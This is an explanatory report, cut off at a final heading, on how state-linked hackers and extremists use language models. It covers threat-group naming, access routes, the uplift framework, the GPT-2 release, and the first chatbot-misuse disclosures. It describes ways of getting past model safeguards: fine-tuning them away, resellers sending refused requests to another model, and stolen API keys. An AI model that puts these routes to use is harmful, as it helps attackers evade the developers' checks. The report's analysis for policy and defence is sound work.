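# State-sponsored hackers, terrorists and access to language models

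## Who the actors are and what it means for a model to raise their capability

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making this prediction repeatedly. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that its developer adjusts during training. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, had about 1.5 billion weights, according to Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and powerful enough computers can run the model. GPT-2 could do little more than continue a passage of text. Its successors answer questions and write software, and people now also set them up as agents, using a program that passes the model's output to tools such as a command line and returns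 the results, so that the model can work through many steps by itself.

Since GPT-2, developers deciding whether to release a model have asked whether state-backed hackers or terrorists would gain from it. The answer depends on who the group is, how it would get the model, what it could do with the model that it couldn't do before, and what it would have used otherwise.

### Kinds of actor

Most of the known cases involve hackers who work for governments. Microsoft defines a nation-state actor as anyone who hacks on behalf of a state-aligned programme, whether for spying, money or revenge. Four countries dominate Western reporting. The US intelligence assessment for 2026 ranks China and Russia as the most persistent adversaries in cyberspace and treats Iran and North Korea as continuing threats, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. The most capable groups are usually called advanced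 persistent threats, or APTs. Solaiman and colleagues, who put APTs at the top of a three-tier ranking of possible misusers, define them as highly skilled, well-resourced groups with a long-term agenda.

Governments also buy this work from outsiders, so it is not always clear who counts as a state actor. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on customers it caught misusing its Claude models, describes several examples. A consultant in Bamako used Claude to build a telephone surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. A small team of Russian freelancers designing software for a swarm of attack drones claimed to have funding from the defence ministry, but Anthropic could not verify this and judged that the team was not a state entity. "State-linked" is the safer term for such people because it covers both government employees and people whom investigators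 have only tied to a government.

The choice of four countries also reflects who named them. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber among the risks to his country's infrastructure, though he did not allege that anyone had used either against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Microsoft reserves the family name Tornado for American state hackers, but its public list includes no group with that name.

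Some armed groups have a state sponsor. The Houthi movement, which Iran arms and which controls most of northern Yemen, and Hezbollah in Lebanon have territory, budgets and engineers, but no national research base. The United States lists both as terrorist organisations, alongside groups such as al-Qaeda and Islamic State that have no state sponsor and fewer resources. The *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026), a speech by the US Director of National Intelligence to the House intelligence committee, names al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, Islamic State's branch in South Asia and Islamic State in Syria as among the most likely to be plotting attacks abroad. It describes the risk from states as broader in scope.

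Lone attackers often draw on an organisation's propaganda but get no money, training or colleagues from it. Many developers have this kind of person, with little expertise, in mind when they write safety rules about biological weapons.

Criminals are included here only for comparison. They want many of the same things from a model that spies want, and they leave more traces. When a criminal crew and an intelligence service do similar work with the same model, the work cannot have depended on ties to a state. In 2026, for example, Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group, affiliates of the extortion gang ShinyHunters and a single French-speaking activist had all run agents against many victims at once. The company concluded that intent now distinguishes these classes of attacker better than skill does.

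### What the names mean

Security companies name hacking groups before they know who is in them, and each company has its own scheme. Microsoft has named groups after weather since 2023. The second word of a name gives the group's country (Typhoon for China, Blizzard for Russia, Sandstorm for Iran, Sleet for North Korea) or marks it as criminal (Tempest), and the first word distinguishes it from other groups with the same second word. Microsoft labels a group it has not yet classified with the word Storm and four digits.

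Google inherited a numbered scheme when it bought the security firm Mandiant in 2022. In that scheme, as Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* sets out, APT marks a state-sponsored group, FIN a group that is after money, and UNC a cluster of activity that analysts have not yet categorised. With Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) the company began replacing the APT and FIN numbers with code names in July 2026, but it kept UNC. CrowdStrike, another large security firm, uses animals. One group from each of the four countries looks like this:

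| Country | Microsoft | Google, older | Google, from July 2026 | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Brass Typhoon | APT41 | Spire Castle | Wicked Panda |
| Russia | Midnight Blizzard | APT29 | Ice Relic | Cozy Bear |
| Iran | Mint Sandstorm | APT35 | Rich Ion | Charming Kitten |
| North Korea | Onyx Sleet | APT45 | Grass Neptune | Silent Chollima |

The rows simplify how the companies' names correspond. Microsoft's list matches Wicked Panda to two Microsoft groups, Brass Typhoon and Leopard Typhoon. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that exact comparisons are rarely possible, because no two organisations see the same activity. CyberScoop's *Google's solution to hacker name confusion?* reports that Microsoft and CrowdStrike agreed in June 2025 to map their names onto each other, without trying to merge them.

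An UNC number lets a company publish before it has identified the group behind an attack. *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution* (Collier and Ronis, 2023) gives the example of the 2020 SolarWinds break-in, in which hackers reached many organisations through one supplier's software. Mandiant immediately labelled the hackers UNC2452 and merged that cluster into APT29 only many months later. Analysts start by grouping technical traces such as internet addresses, then describe how the group behaves, and only then, if ever, name a sponsor. They can be sure that Russia is behind an operation but unsure which Russian group carried it out.

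Anthropic's labels work differently. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", and the company gives a number to any actor it finds abusing AI. Most of its 2026 numbers that begin with 1 belong to actors in China, those with 2 to Russians and those with 3 to Iranians, but the list also takes in a dating-app studio and several Chinese AI companies. A GTG number is therefore no sign of a state link. (GTG-1002, the spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, seems to be the GTG-10002 of its later report.)

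All these names are matters of judgement. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (2025) examined whether behaviour alone can identify a hacking group. It found that 64% of groups showed no behaviour specific to them, even after the researchers added further techniques and the software flaws each group exploits. AI may make groups harder to identify, since Anthropic's investigators no longer treat a sophisticated attack as a reliable sign of a sophisticated attacker.

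### Four routes to a model

The simplest way to get access is through an account on a hosted model, which runs only on the developer's computers. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, but users there reach it through rented servers abroad and through resellers who open accounts under false identities. Bans slow them down, but sometimes only a little. Anthropic closed one reseller's accounts in May 2026, and the operator was back within days.

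An open-weight model is one that anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall the copies and by default cannot see what people do with them. Users can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of chosen texts. The remaining obstacles are expertise and the cost of computers.

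Hackers can steal access to a model or the model's weights. Thieves often steal API keys, the passwords with which a customer's software calls a hosted model. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, which put the cost on their owners and hid his traffic among theirs. But the developer still runs the model and can cancel the key. A thief who stole the weights could run the model as if he had downloaded it, without the developer watching. In 2026 a Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Every attempt on the model failed, and Anthropic reports that the keys he stole came from customers and that he never got into its own systems.

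The last route is to train one's own model. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models at about $6 million in early 2024 prices, which is trivial for a state but a serious sum for most armed groups. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than Llama 2. Distillation, training a model on a stronger one's outputs, lowers the cost. A government can also use models built by its domestic companies.

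Actors combine these routes. The Malian surveillance platform ran on local models inside the intelligence service, and its builder used Claude only to design and write the software. When Anthropic closed his account, he lost that help, but the platform kept running.

### Uplift and the marginal effect of release

Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with a model than without it. Anthropic looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation, so a model that halves the time a group needs for each attack gives uplift even if the group's success rate stays the same.

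A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to compare it with other models the actor could use. Kapoor and colleagues built their framework around this comparison. They define the marginal risk of open models as the risk to society that their misuse adds beyond that of closed models or older technology such as web search. An analyst using the framework first identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The analyst then describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily new defences could meet it, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They judged those six insufficient to show that open models had increased the danger, but did not call them wrong.

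The choice of baseline can decide how much a model appears to raise an attacker's capability. An open model may add a good deal compared with web search, but very little compared with a hosted model whose safeguards are easy to get around. Kapoor and colleagues judged in February 2024 that open models added little to the risk of automated searches for software flaws, partly because such tools had long existed and partly because they knew of no attacker who had used an open model that way. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that more capable models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. That judgement needs redoing, because by 2026 Anthropic was describing hackers in China who used Claude, a hosted model, to search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products.

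The same subtraction works for a single actor and for any kind of release. The marginal effect of release is how much more an actor achieves with the released model than with the best alternative it could otherwise get. Suppose, as an invented example, that a small group attempts 100 intrusions. It completes 2 unaided, 9 with a model that anyone can download, and 10 with a new model. The new model's uplift is 8 intrusions, but the marginal effect of its release is only 1. A state group is more capable at the start and has built its own model.

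| Invented figures, per 100 attempts | Unaided | Best alternative | New model | Uplift | Marginal effect of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 2 | 9 (free download) | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| State group | 40 | 58 (own model) | 60 | 20 | 2 |

For the small group, AI has multiplied successful intrusions by five, a gain of eight, and the new release accounts for one of those eight. If no free download had existed, the release would have accounted for all eight. The state group's figure depends on how good its own model is. If that model had brought it only to 45, the marginal effect would be 15. The number of attempts also matters, since a state group that makes 1,000 attempts a year gains 20 intrusions from a marginal effect of 2 per 100.

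A marginal effect describes one release on one date, so several releases can each have a small marginal effect and still add up to a large uplift. Suppose the small group had gone from 2 intrusions to 10 through eight successive releases, each adding one. Every developer could truthfully report a marginal effect of 1, but together they would have supplied the whole uplift of 8.

Alternatives keep improving, so if an equally good model will be available to download in six months, withholding the new one delays access to that capability by six months. A small group that makes 100 attempts in that period completes one fewer intrusion, and after that the delay has no further effect. For the state group, the length of the delay depends on its own engineers' progress, whatever anyone else publishes. The value of the delay depends mostly on defenders, who may use it to repair the flaws that the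 model can find. Waiting also leaves the developer free to publish later, which matters because published weights cannot be taken back.

### Why the evidence is thin

Researchers can rarely fill in such a table with real numbers because the most skilled groups try to avoid detection. When OpenAI's staff monitored public forums for misuse of GPT-2, they could observe amateurs, but Solaiman and colleagues conceded that finding little there did not rule out work by governments.

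Each developer also sees only its own platform. Anthropic can read what a missile engineer asks Claude, but it has described its view of one such weapons programme as limited, and it can no longer see an influence campaign once the posts leave Claude. With a downloaded model, the developer usually sees nothing. Companies that also investigate break-ins have a second source of evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of other firms' tools as well as of Google's Gemini, and *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) draws on Google's findings about Chinese and North Korean hackers. Even so, investigators can count only the intrusions that somebody noticed.

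The largest published dataset, described in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Guru, Moix and Klein chose accounts for which they had enough detail, so the sample does not represent all misuse, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their score measures how worrying an actor's use of the model was and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

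Above all, the evidence lacks a comparison group. Nobody knows how those 832 users would have fared without Claude, or with another model. Anthropic's statement that its 2026 cases would earlier have needed many skilled operators is an expert's estimate of uplift and does not establish the marginal effect. Occasionally an actor's behavior shows what the alternative is. The reseller that Anthropic banned in May 2026, for example, had built its service to send requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Controlled trials can provide a comparison, but only by using volunteers in place of attackers. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations of open-weight models still do not systematically compare them with existing tools. Even a sound comparison made at release can become outdated, because users continue to fine-tune the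 model.

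## The GPT-2 release of 2019 and the test with extremist texts

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research company in San Francisco, announced GPT-2 but declined to publish the full model. GPT-2 had learned from 8 million web pages and could continue a short opening passage for a page or more, though not reliably. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) estimated that it wrote reasonable text about half the time on subjects common online, such as Brexit, and did worse on technical ones. The model also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water.

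OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and produce spam and phishing messages (which trick people into giving up passwords). People already did these things by hand or with cruder software, so the worry was mainly that the model would make them cheaper. The company mentioned political actors who ran fake accounts and teams of trolls, but it named no government or terrorist group that wanted such a model. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data, and published a version about a twelfth of the size. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, but withholding the model would at least limit how many organisations could publish one at first, and would give people time to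 discuss what such models might do.

By May the company had settled on staged release, which meant publishing larger and larger versions and watching for misuse in between.

| 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had published (weights) | OpenAI's main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355 million | Much less risky than the full model, and many others could train one like it |
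| August | 774 million | Little sign of misuse and many useful applications |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse, and text only slightly more credible than the 774 million version's |

Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the full model under agreements with OpenAI. The standard contract required partners to get OpenAI's approval before publishing, which the company could refuse only on safety grounds. One of the four was the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies.

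### What OpenAI could see of each tier

The lowest of the three tiers in Solaiman and colleagues' ranking consists of people with little skill or money, who may be ideologically motivated or just curious. They can still do harm. Twitter users with no special skills got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages, and Microsoft had to withdraw it. People in the middle tier can program well enough to build a product for abuse, such as a spam tool. The top tier consists of state-backed groups and other advanced persistent threats.

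OpenAI's staff watched websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. They found people who understood little about machine learning talking about misusing GPT-2. The staff attributed this talk to press coverage of the announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. Programmers in the middle tier had connected GPT-2 to the discussion sites Reddit and Discord and shared their code openly. Malicious groups organise on those sites too, but the staff saw no sign that anyone had turned the code into a working tool for abuse. In November they still found people discussing spam and phishing, but no code or documentation for either.

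This method could not detect the top tier, because it treated public discussion as an early sign of private work, and state hackers don't plan their operations on open forums. OpenAI also could not see what they did with a downloaded copy of the model. The company considered tracking such groups a job for governments and specialised firms and would not devote significant resources to it. Yet Solaiman and colleagues thought that APTs were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2. They also disclosed, without details, that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. These experiments could have been anything from defensive studies to trials of automated propaganda, but they show that governments were interested at a time when discussion on the forums had died down. OpenAI's "minimal evidence" of planned misuse can therefore only describe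 the two lower tiers.

### Four ideologies, four models

CTEC's researchers, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, wanted to know whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. A group might use it to introduce potential recruits to its ideas, or to signal to existing supporters by inserting extreme text into ordinary online conversations. Their study is dated October 2019 and came out the next month, alongside the full model, as an appendix to the updated report by Solaiman and colleagues, which all three also co-authored.

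The team collected texts for four ideologies and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each collection. The white-supremacist texts were manifestos by five attackers, and the jihadist ones were translated speeches by the leader of Islamic State. The anarchist collection came mostly from a radical environmentalist magazine. The team found few recent Marxist-Leninist texts by non-state groups, so it relied heavily on older political works, including books by Lenin and Mao. The four collections therefore differed in genre and period as well as ideology.

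The researchers generated about 50 prompted outputs from each model, along with several dozen unprompted ones. Each prompted output started from the same neutral half-sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. The model continued it, then continued from its own last sentence three more times, and the team joined the four passages. This made the outputs long enough to show whether the model would stay on topic.

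No accepted scale exists for how ideological a text is, so the researchers measured vocabulary. They used a standard score that rises when a word is frequent in one set of texts and falls when it is common in all of them, and listed the ten highest-scoring words for each model. The unmodified GPT-2 wrote about a mixture of subjects, whereas the fine-tuned models used the characteristic words of their sources. Software then sorted the outputs into four topics by the words they shared, and the ideologies formed clear clusters. A different sorting method separated the ideologies less clearly. The right-wing topic did not stand out, and one list of typical words contained both "European" and "anarchist".

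These measures show that fine-tuning had taught the models their sources' vocabulary, as intended, but they show much less about whether the arguments were coherent. When the researchers read the output, they found mostly consistent messages, with some lapses. The white-supremacist model, for example, produced a passage attacking Christianity, apparently because one of the manifestos sets out hostile arguments in order to rebut them. Because of such lapses, a propagandist would have had to read the output before posting it.

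CTEC tested detection with Grover, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had built to write and recognise fake news. In a small sample, Grover's accuracy dropped steeply on text from the fine-tuned models. It still labelled a few of the machine-written texts correctly, and it recognised human writing nearly every time. CTEC's researchers argued that this could be enough, since an analyst would have reason to suspect a language model if even one or two per cent of a network's posts were flagged.

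That argument depends on how rarely Grover flags human posts by mistake. Suppose it flags 2% of machine-written posts. If it wrongly flags one human post in a thousand, an automated account with 1,000 posts gets about 20 flags and a human account with as many posts gets about 1. If it wrongly flags one in a hundred, the human account gets about 10, and among many thousands of human accounts some will reach 20 by chance. A small sample can't distinguish these two error rates. OpenAI estimated in August 2019 that a detector in real use would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

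CTEC did not test whether the text would persuade anyone, or whether an extremist group would bother to produce it. Its planned next step was a survey asking experts and lay people to tell real extremist texts from fake ones, which would have measured plausibility. The study also did not compare the model with what such groups could do without it. They could already copy the original manifestos for free, and they had unpaid supporters to write for them. The strongest case for uplift is that a model could help them post in volume. The researchers pointed out that extremists often try to overwhelm the comments under a video or news story, where a post only needs to be roughly relevant. A model that varied its wording would help with that more than copying would, but nobody measured how much.

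The closest evidence on how readers respond comes from news stories. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch showed people stories that GPT-2 had generated from the opening of a *New York Times* article about a North Korean ship. For each of the three larger versions of the model, 200 readers rated the stories' credibility on a ten-point scale. Solaiman and colleagues report average ratings of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. The 0.19-point difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant.

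Because the 774 million version was already public, the 0.19-point difference directly estimates what the November release added on this one measure. OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to publish. But averages understate what a careful propagandist would gain by choosing the best output. The full model received 19 perfect ratings and the smaller one 14, which suggests a somewhat larger benefit for such a person, though the numbers are small.

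The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher later did in public roughly what CTEC had done in private. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, he fine-tuned a newer open-weight model on three and a half years of posts from a notoriously toxic board on the forum 4chan, then released it on 4chan to see how users would react. He called it a prank, and no extremist group was involved.

### Prompting without fine-tuning

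In 2020 OpenAI built GPT-3, which was about a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and offered it only as a hosted model. CTEC got access through OpenAI's academic programme. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) describes how much less work GPT-3 needed than GPT-2.

To test GPT-2, researchers collected a large set of manifestos and trained the model on them for 10 to 12 hours. They used a modest rented computer to match the means of a group without a state sponsor. The trained model's output always sounded like a manifesto, and a model trained on one ideology could not easily switch to another. GPT-3 needed only a few examples in the prompt, the text a user types in. It picked up both the views and the format from these examples, so the same model could imitate a manifesto, a forum thread with several voices or a set of questions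 and answers. It could also write in Russian when the instructions were in English, though with more grammatical errors.

In one test, McGuffie and Newhouse needed only three examples to get GPT-3 to answer like a believer in QAnon, an American conspiracy theory. They first asked it about QAnon without examples and got mostly accurate, neutral answers. They then put three question-and-answer pairs written from a believer's point of view before the same questions. GPT-3 answered as a believer would, even when they asked about more obscure parts of the theory. They took their published examples from the first or second attempt at each prompt, which limits cherry-picking, but they gave no success rate.

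Prompting removed the need for a collection of texts, for training time and for most of the skill. It also made the user depend on OpenAI, whereas a group with its own copy of GPT-2 had more work to do but nobody to stop it. McGuffie and Newhouse thought OpenAI's precautions strong and saw the main danger in unregulated copies of GPT-3. Running a model of that size still took the resources of a large company, so an extremist group would have depended on someone else to host one. (Other organisations did later publish models of this kind.)

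The evidence on persuasion was no better than in 2019. McGuffie and Newhouse listed four features of online material that earlier research had linked to radicalisation, including a strong group identity and the appearance of a large movement, and found that GPT-3 could imitate such material. This doesn't show that the imitations would radicalise a reader, and they again proposed a survey on whether readers would find such text believable and effective. They also saw a reason for doubt, since extremists tend to distrust outsiders and might come to distrust unfamiliar posts too if they learned that machines were writing posts.

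### Students rebuild the model

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had copied the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google had lent him powerful computers for free through a programme for researchers.

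Leahy changed his mind within a week, after a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An earlier hour-long conversation with OpenAI staff had not persuaded him. He still thought GPT-2 itself fairly harmless, but he was now convinced that someone would one day build a dangerous model, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before then.

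Leahy's copy of GPT-2 performed poorly. Researchers compare such models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. Leahy's *Addendum* gives perplexities of 44 for his model and 19 for OpenAI's on one standard test, and 109 and 9 on another. He suspected that his model wrote worse than even the smallest GPT-2. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but small differences in the training set-up had spoiled the result. He believed he could fix them, but he still held the model back, partly because it might give others a head start.

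Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 in August 2019. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that the pair had no previous experience with language models. The students adapted the published code of Grover, rebuilt the training data from links on Reddit and used computing that Google donated, which would have cost about $50,000 to rent. Their model's perplexity was close to GPT-2's on most tests. They published the weights and the data, arguing that many others could replicate the work and that defenders needed the model.

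By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version more than five times the size. In November OpenAI conceded that "motivated actors can replicate language models without model release". Costs kept falling, and a programmer could later train the smallest GPT-2, the 124-million-parameter version, in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison 2024).

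### Whom the delay affected

Solaiman and colleagues concluded that staged release would mainly affect the low and middle tiers of misuser. Their reasoning about the top tier is sound but limited. A state-backed group could pay $50,000 many times over and hire people with more experience than two students. Leahy's failure suggests that such a group might have needed several attempts, so withholding the model could have delayed it by some months. But this is an inference from what such groups could afford. OpenAI had not observed any of them trying to copy the model or being held up by its absence.

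The effect on the lowest tier also looks small, because OpenAI's monitoring suggested that these people could do little with the versions they already had, so a larger one would have added little. Solaiman and colleagues worried more about somebody building an easy-to-use interface, as had happened with face-swapping videos and with a tool for knocking websites offline. A website called Talk to Transformer already let anyone type an opening and read GPT-2's continuation.

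That leaves people who could fine-tune a downloaded model but couldn't train one from scratch. CTEC was in roughly this position, using a modest rented computer. Until August, the largest models these people could download were the 355 million version and a slightly larger one that Leahy had published. That month they gained both the 774 million version and the Brown copy. For them the delay lasted about six months, three fewer than OpenAI's own timetable suggests. What the delay prevented is unknown, because OpenAI saw nobody in this group misusing the available versions.

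The Brown release also shows that such a delay ends as soon as one capable team gives everybody the model, so Leahy's restraint did not lengthen it. By November other organisations had released larger language models, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

### Hype, harm to research and the value of practice

Many researchers disliked the decision from the start. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reported in February 2019 that some accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making it harder for others to check its work, while some called the announcement a publicity stunt. In 2026, John Thickstun's *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story* still used GPT-2 as an example of a company warning of danger and, in doing so, telling investors how powerful its product was. OpenAI did gain a great deal of attention, but that doesn't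 establish its motive, and a company could benefit from a warning that was also correct.

Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for detecting text that the same models had generated (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). Grover's developers had reached a similar view from their own experiments.

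OpenAI's tests partly contradicted this. Solaiman and colleagues built a detector from RoBERTa, a model designed to analyse text rather than write it. The detector recognised the full GPT-2's output about 95% of the time and did better than one built from a GPT-2 of the same size. In May, OpenAI had also published some 250,000 sample outputs for each version and setting, so outsiders could work on detection without the weights. Those samples didn't show what a fine-tuned model would write, though, and CTEC had found that detection failed on fine-tuned text. Cohen therefore had a reasonable argument about fine-tuned models, and in November OpenAI gave detection research as a reason for publishing the full model.

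Others objected that people would adapt to GPT-2. An open letter urging OpenAI to publish the model compared it with Photoshop, and *GPT 2*, an encyclopedia article, quotes the letter's argument that society had coped with the image editor "precisely because everyone knows about Photoshop". The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay by the Stanford student Eric Zelikman, replied to the letter. Zelikman argued that a flood of fake text would do more damage than fake pictures, because people use pictures mostly to support what they say in words, and that the obvious remedies, such as ending anonymity online, had drawbacks. But he conceded that governments and large corporations, which would gain most from the model, could build it themselves. He argued for withholding it to give lawmakers time and to practise with a model whose dangers were limited.

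Some sceptics accepted the defence that the staged release was useful practice. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that it had done little because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, argued that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had to create them. Developers later withheld other models, most prominently Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026.

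Clark later became more cautious about timing. In a 2024 essay that Willison quotes, he compared forecasting AI risks with financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still be badly wrong about when. He saw a serious problem in using imagined future risks to justify present policy. GPT-2 fits the trading comparison well, because the fears of 2019 concerned things that later language models could do far better.

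### Why state hackers seemed uninterested

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it tried to fill the gap in its evidence about advanced persistent threats (APTs), the group at the top of its ranking. Its researchers asked professional threat analysts what they had seen APTs doing. The analysts had noticed no change since the release of GPT-2 in the kinds of operation that might benefit from a language model.

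They thought such models might not be worth a large investment for these groups, because nobody had convincingly shown that a model produced much better text than existing methods did, and techniques for controlling what a model wrote about were at an early stage. Models were also unreliable. OpenAI's researchers gave the example of a disinformation bot that writes sensibly 99% of the time. Its operator still has to employ someone to catch the other 1%, which limits how far the operation can grow. Phishing was already so cheap and productive that every kind of attacker used it, though a language model would probably make it cheaper.

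The analysts' observation is weaker evidence than their reasoning. The detection results suggest that a group would have been hard to notice if it used GPT-2 to draft messages and had a person correct them. The analysts reasoned that a government that already paid people to write propaganda had little to gain from a model whose work a person had to check, whether or not OpenAI published the model.

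Part of that reasoning was already becoming outdated. In September 2020, McGuffie and Newhouse reported that they could control GPT-3's viewpoint with three examples. OpenAI's researchers predicted that language models would eventually become consistent and steerable enough to attract more interest from malicious actors.

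## The first state-linked hackers found using chatbots, 2024 and early 2025

In 2020 threat analysts had seen no sign that state-backed groups wanted a language model. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, such a group needed only an account to use one. Western officials soon warned of misuse but gave few specifics. On 14 February 2024 OpenAI and its major investor, Microsoft, named five state-linked hacking groups whose OpenAI accounts they had closed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) describes each group's activity in one sentence, and Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) gives more detail.

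Microsoft tracks more than 300 hacking groups, 160 of them state-backed, and knows some of the servers they work from. It told OpenAI about activity coming from those servers, and OpenAI could then check what the groups were doing with its models.

### Five groups and their questions

Microsoft ties Forest Blizzard, also known as APT28 or Fancy Bear, to Unit 26165 of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. The group asked about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, which Microsoft thought might relate to the war in Ukraine. It also asked for help with simple scripts for handling files and data.

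North Korea's Emerald Sleet, which overlaps with the group others call Kimsuky, was already posing as universities and charities to draw experts on North Korea into correspondence. It used the models to find more experts and think tanks, draft phishing text, and understand publicly known software flaws.

Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, generated phishing emails. One was made to look like it came from an international development agency, and another was meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the hackers had built. The group also asked for help with ordinary web programming and with code to avoid detection.

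The other two groups were Chinese. Charcoal Typhoon, whose targets include governments, universities and opponents of Chinese policy abroad, used the models to research companies and security tools, debug code and translate messages. It also asked about commands an intruder would use once inside a network. Salmon Typhoon, which has a history of attacking US defence contractors, used the models in 2023 to ask about intelligence agencies, notable individuals and US influence, and to translate technical papers. When it requested code that looked malicious, the model refused.

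Tom Burt, Microsoft's head of customer security, said the spies had used the technology "like any other user". He and his counterpart at OpenAI would not say how many accounts they had closed or how active the accounts had been, according to Arab News' *Microsoft says it caught hackers from China, Russia and Iran* (2024). A spokesman for China's embassy in Washington dismissed the allegations as smears. Microsoft's new ban on state-backed hackers did not extend to its search engine, Bing, so a group that had been asking a chatbot for public information could still search for it there.

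### What OpenAI compared its models with

OpenAI concluded from tests before GPT-4's release that the model, its best at the time, offered attackers "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond publicly available tools that do not use AI. It found the five groups' behaviour consistent with that conclusion. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), outside security experts had tried the model on the main stages of an attack. It was no better than existing tools for scouting a target, exploiting flaws or moving through a network, and it was worse at finding unknown flaws. It also made things up and could process only a limited amount of text at once.

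OpenAI reached the same conclusion about three more groups in *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024). One of them, CyberAv3ngers, has attacked water systems, and public reporting links it to the Revolutionary Guards. Many of its questions were about companies and known security flaws, information that OpenAI said an attacker would once have looked up with a search engine.

OpenAI was therefore estimating uplift, meaning how much GPT-4 helped an attacker who otherwise had a search engine and ordinary hacking software but no language model. The marginal effect of offering GPT-4, when attackers could use other language models instead, could not be larger than the uplift. So if OpenAI was right that the uplift was small, the marginal effect was small too, however good the other models were.

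An experiment published two months after the disclosure cast some doubt on the estimate, because GPT-4 did something existing hacking tools could not. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) tested GPT-4 as an agent on 15 real software flaws that were already public. It exploited 13 of them, including 9 of the 11 that had become public after its training data ended. Two standard hacking tools, ZAP and Metasploit, exploited none of the flaws, nor did GPT-3.5 or any of the open-weight models tested.

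State-backed groups, however, employ people who can exploit a published flaw themselves, so the result is more relevant to how much a model could help amateurs. The agent also worked from written descriptions of the flaws. OpenAI's next model, GPT-4o, did badly on puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the player has to work out how to break in. With ten attempts at each puzzle, it solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at university level and 1% at professional level, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024).

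The experiment does show that the five groups' behaviour was poor evidence of what GPT-4 could do. In OpenAI and Microsoft's accounts, the groups asked questions and requested pieces of text or code, and nobody reported that they had built an agent. Bajak (2024), in *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use*, reported that Edward Amoroso, a former security chief at AT&T, acknowledged that the threat might not be immediately obvious but expected language models to become one of the most powerful weapons of every state's military.

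### Google's survey of Gemini

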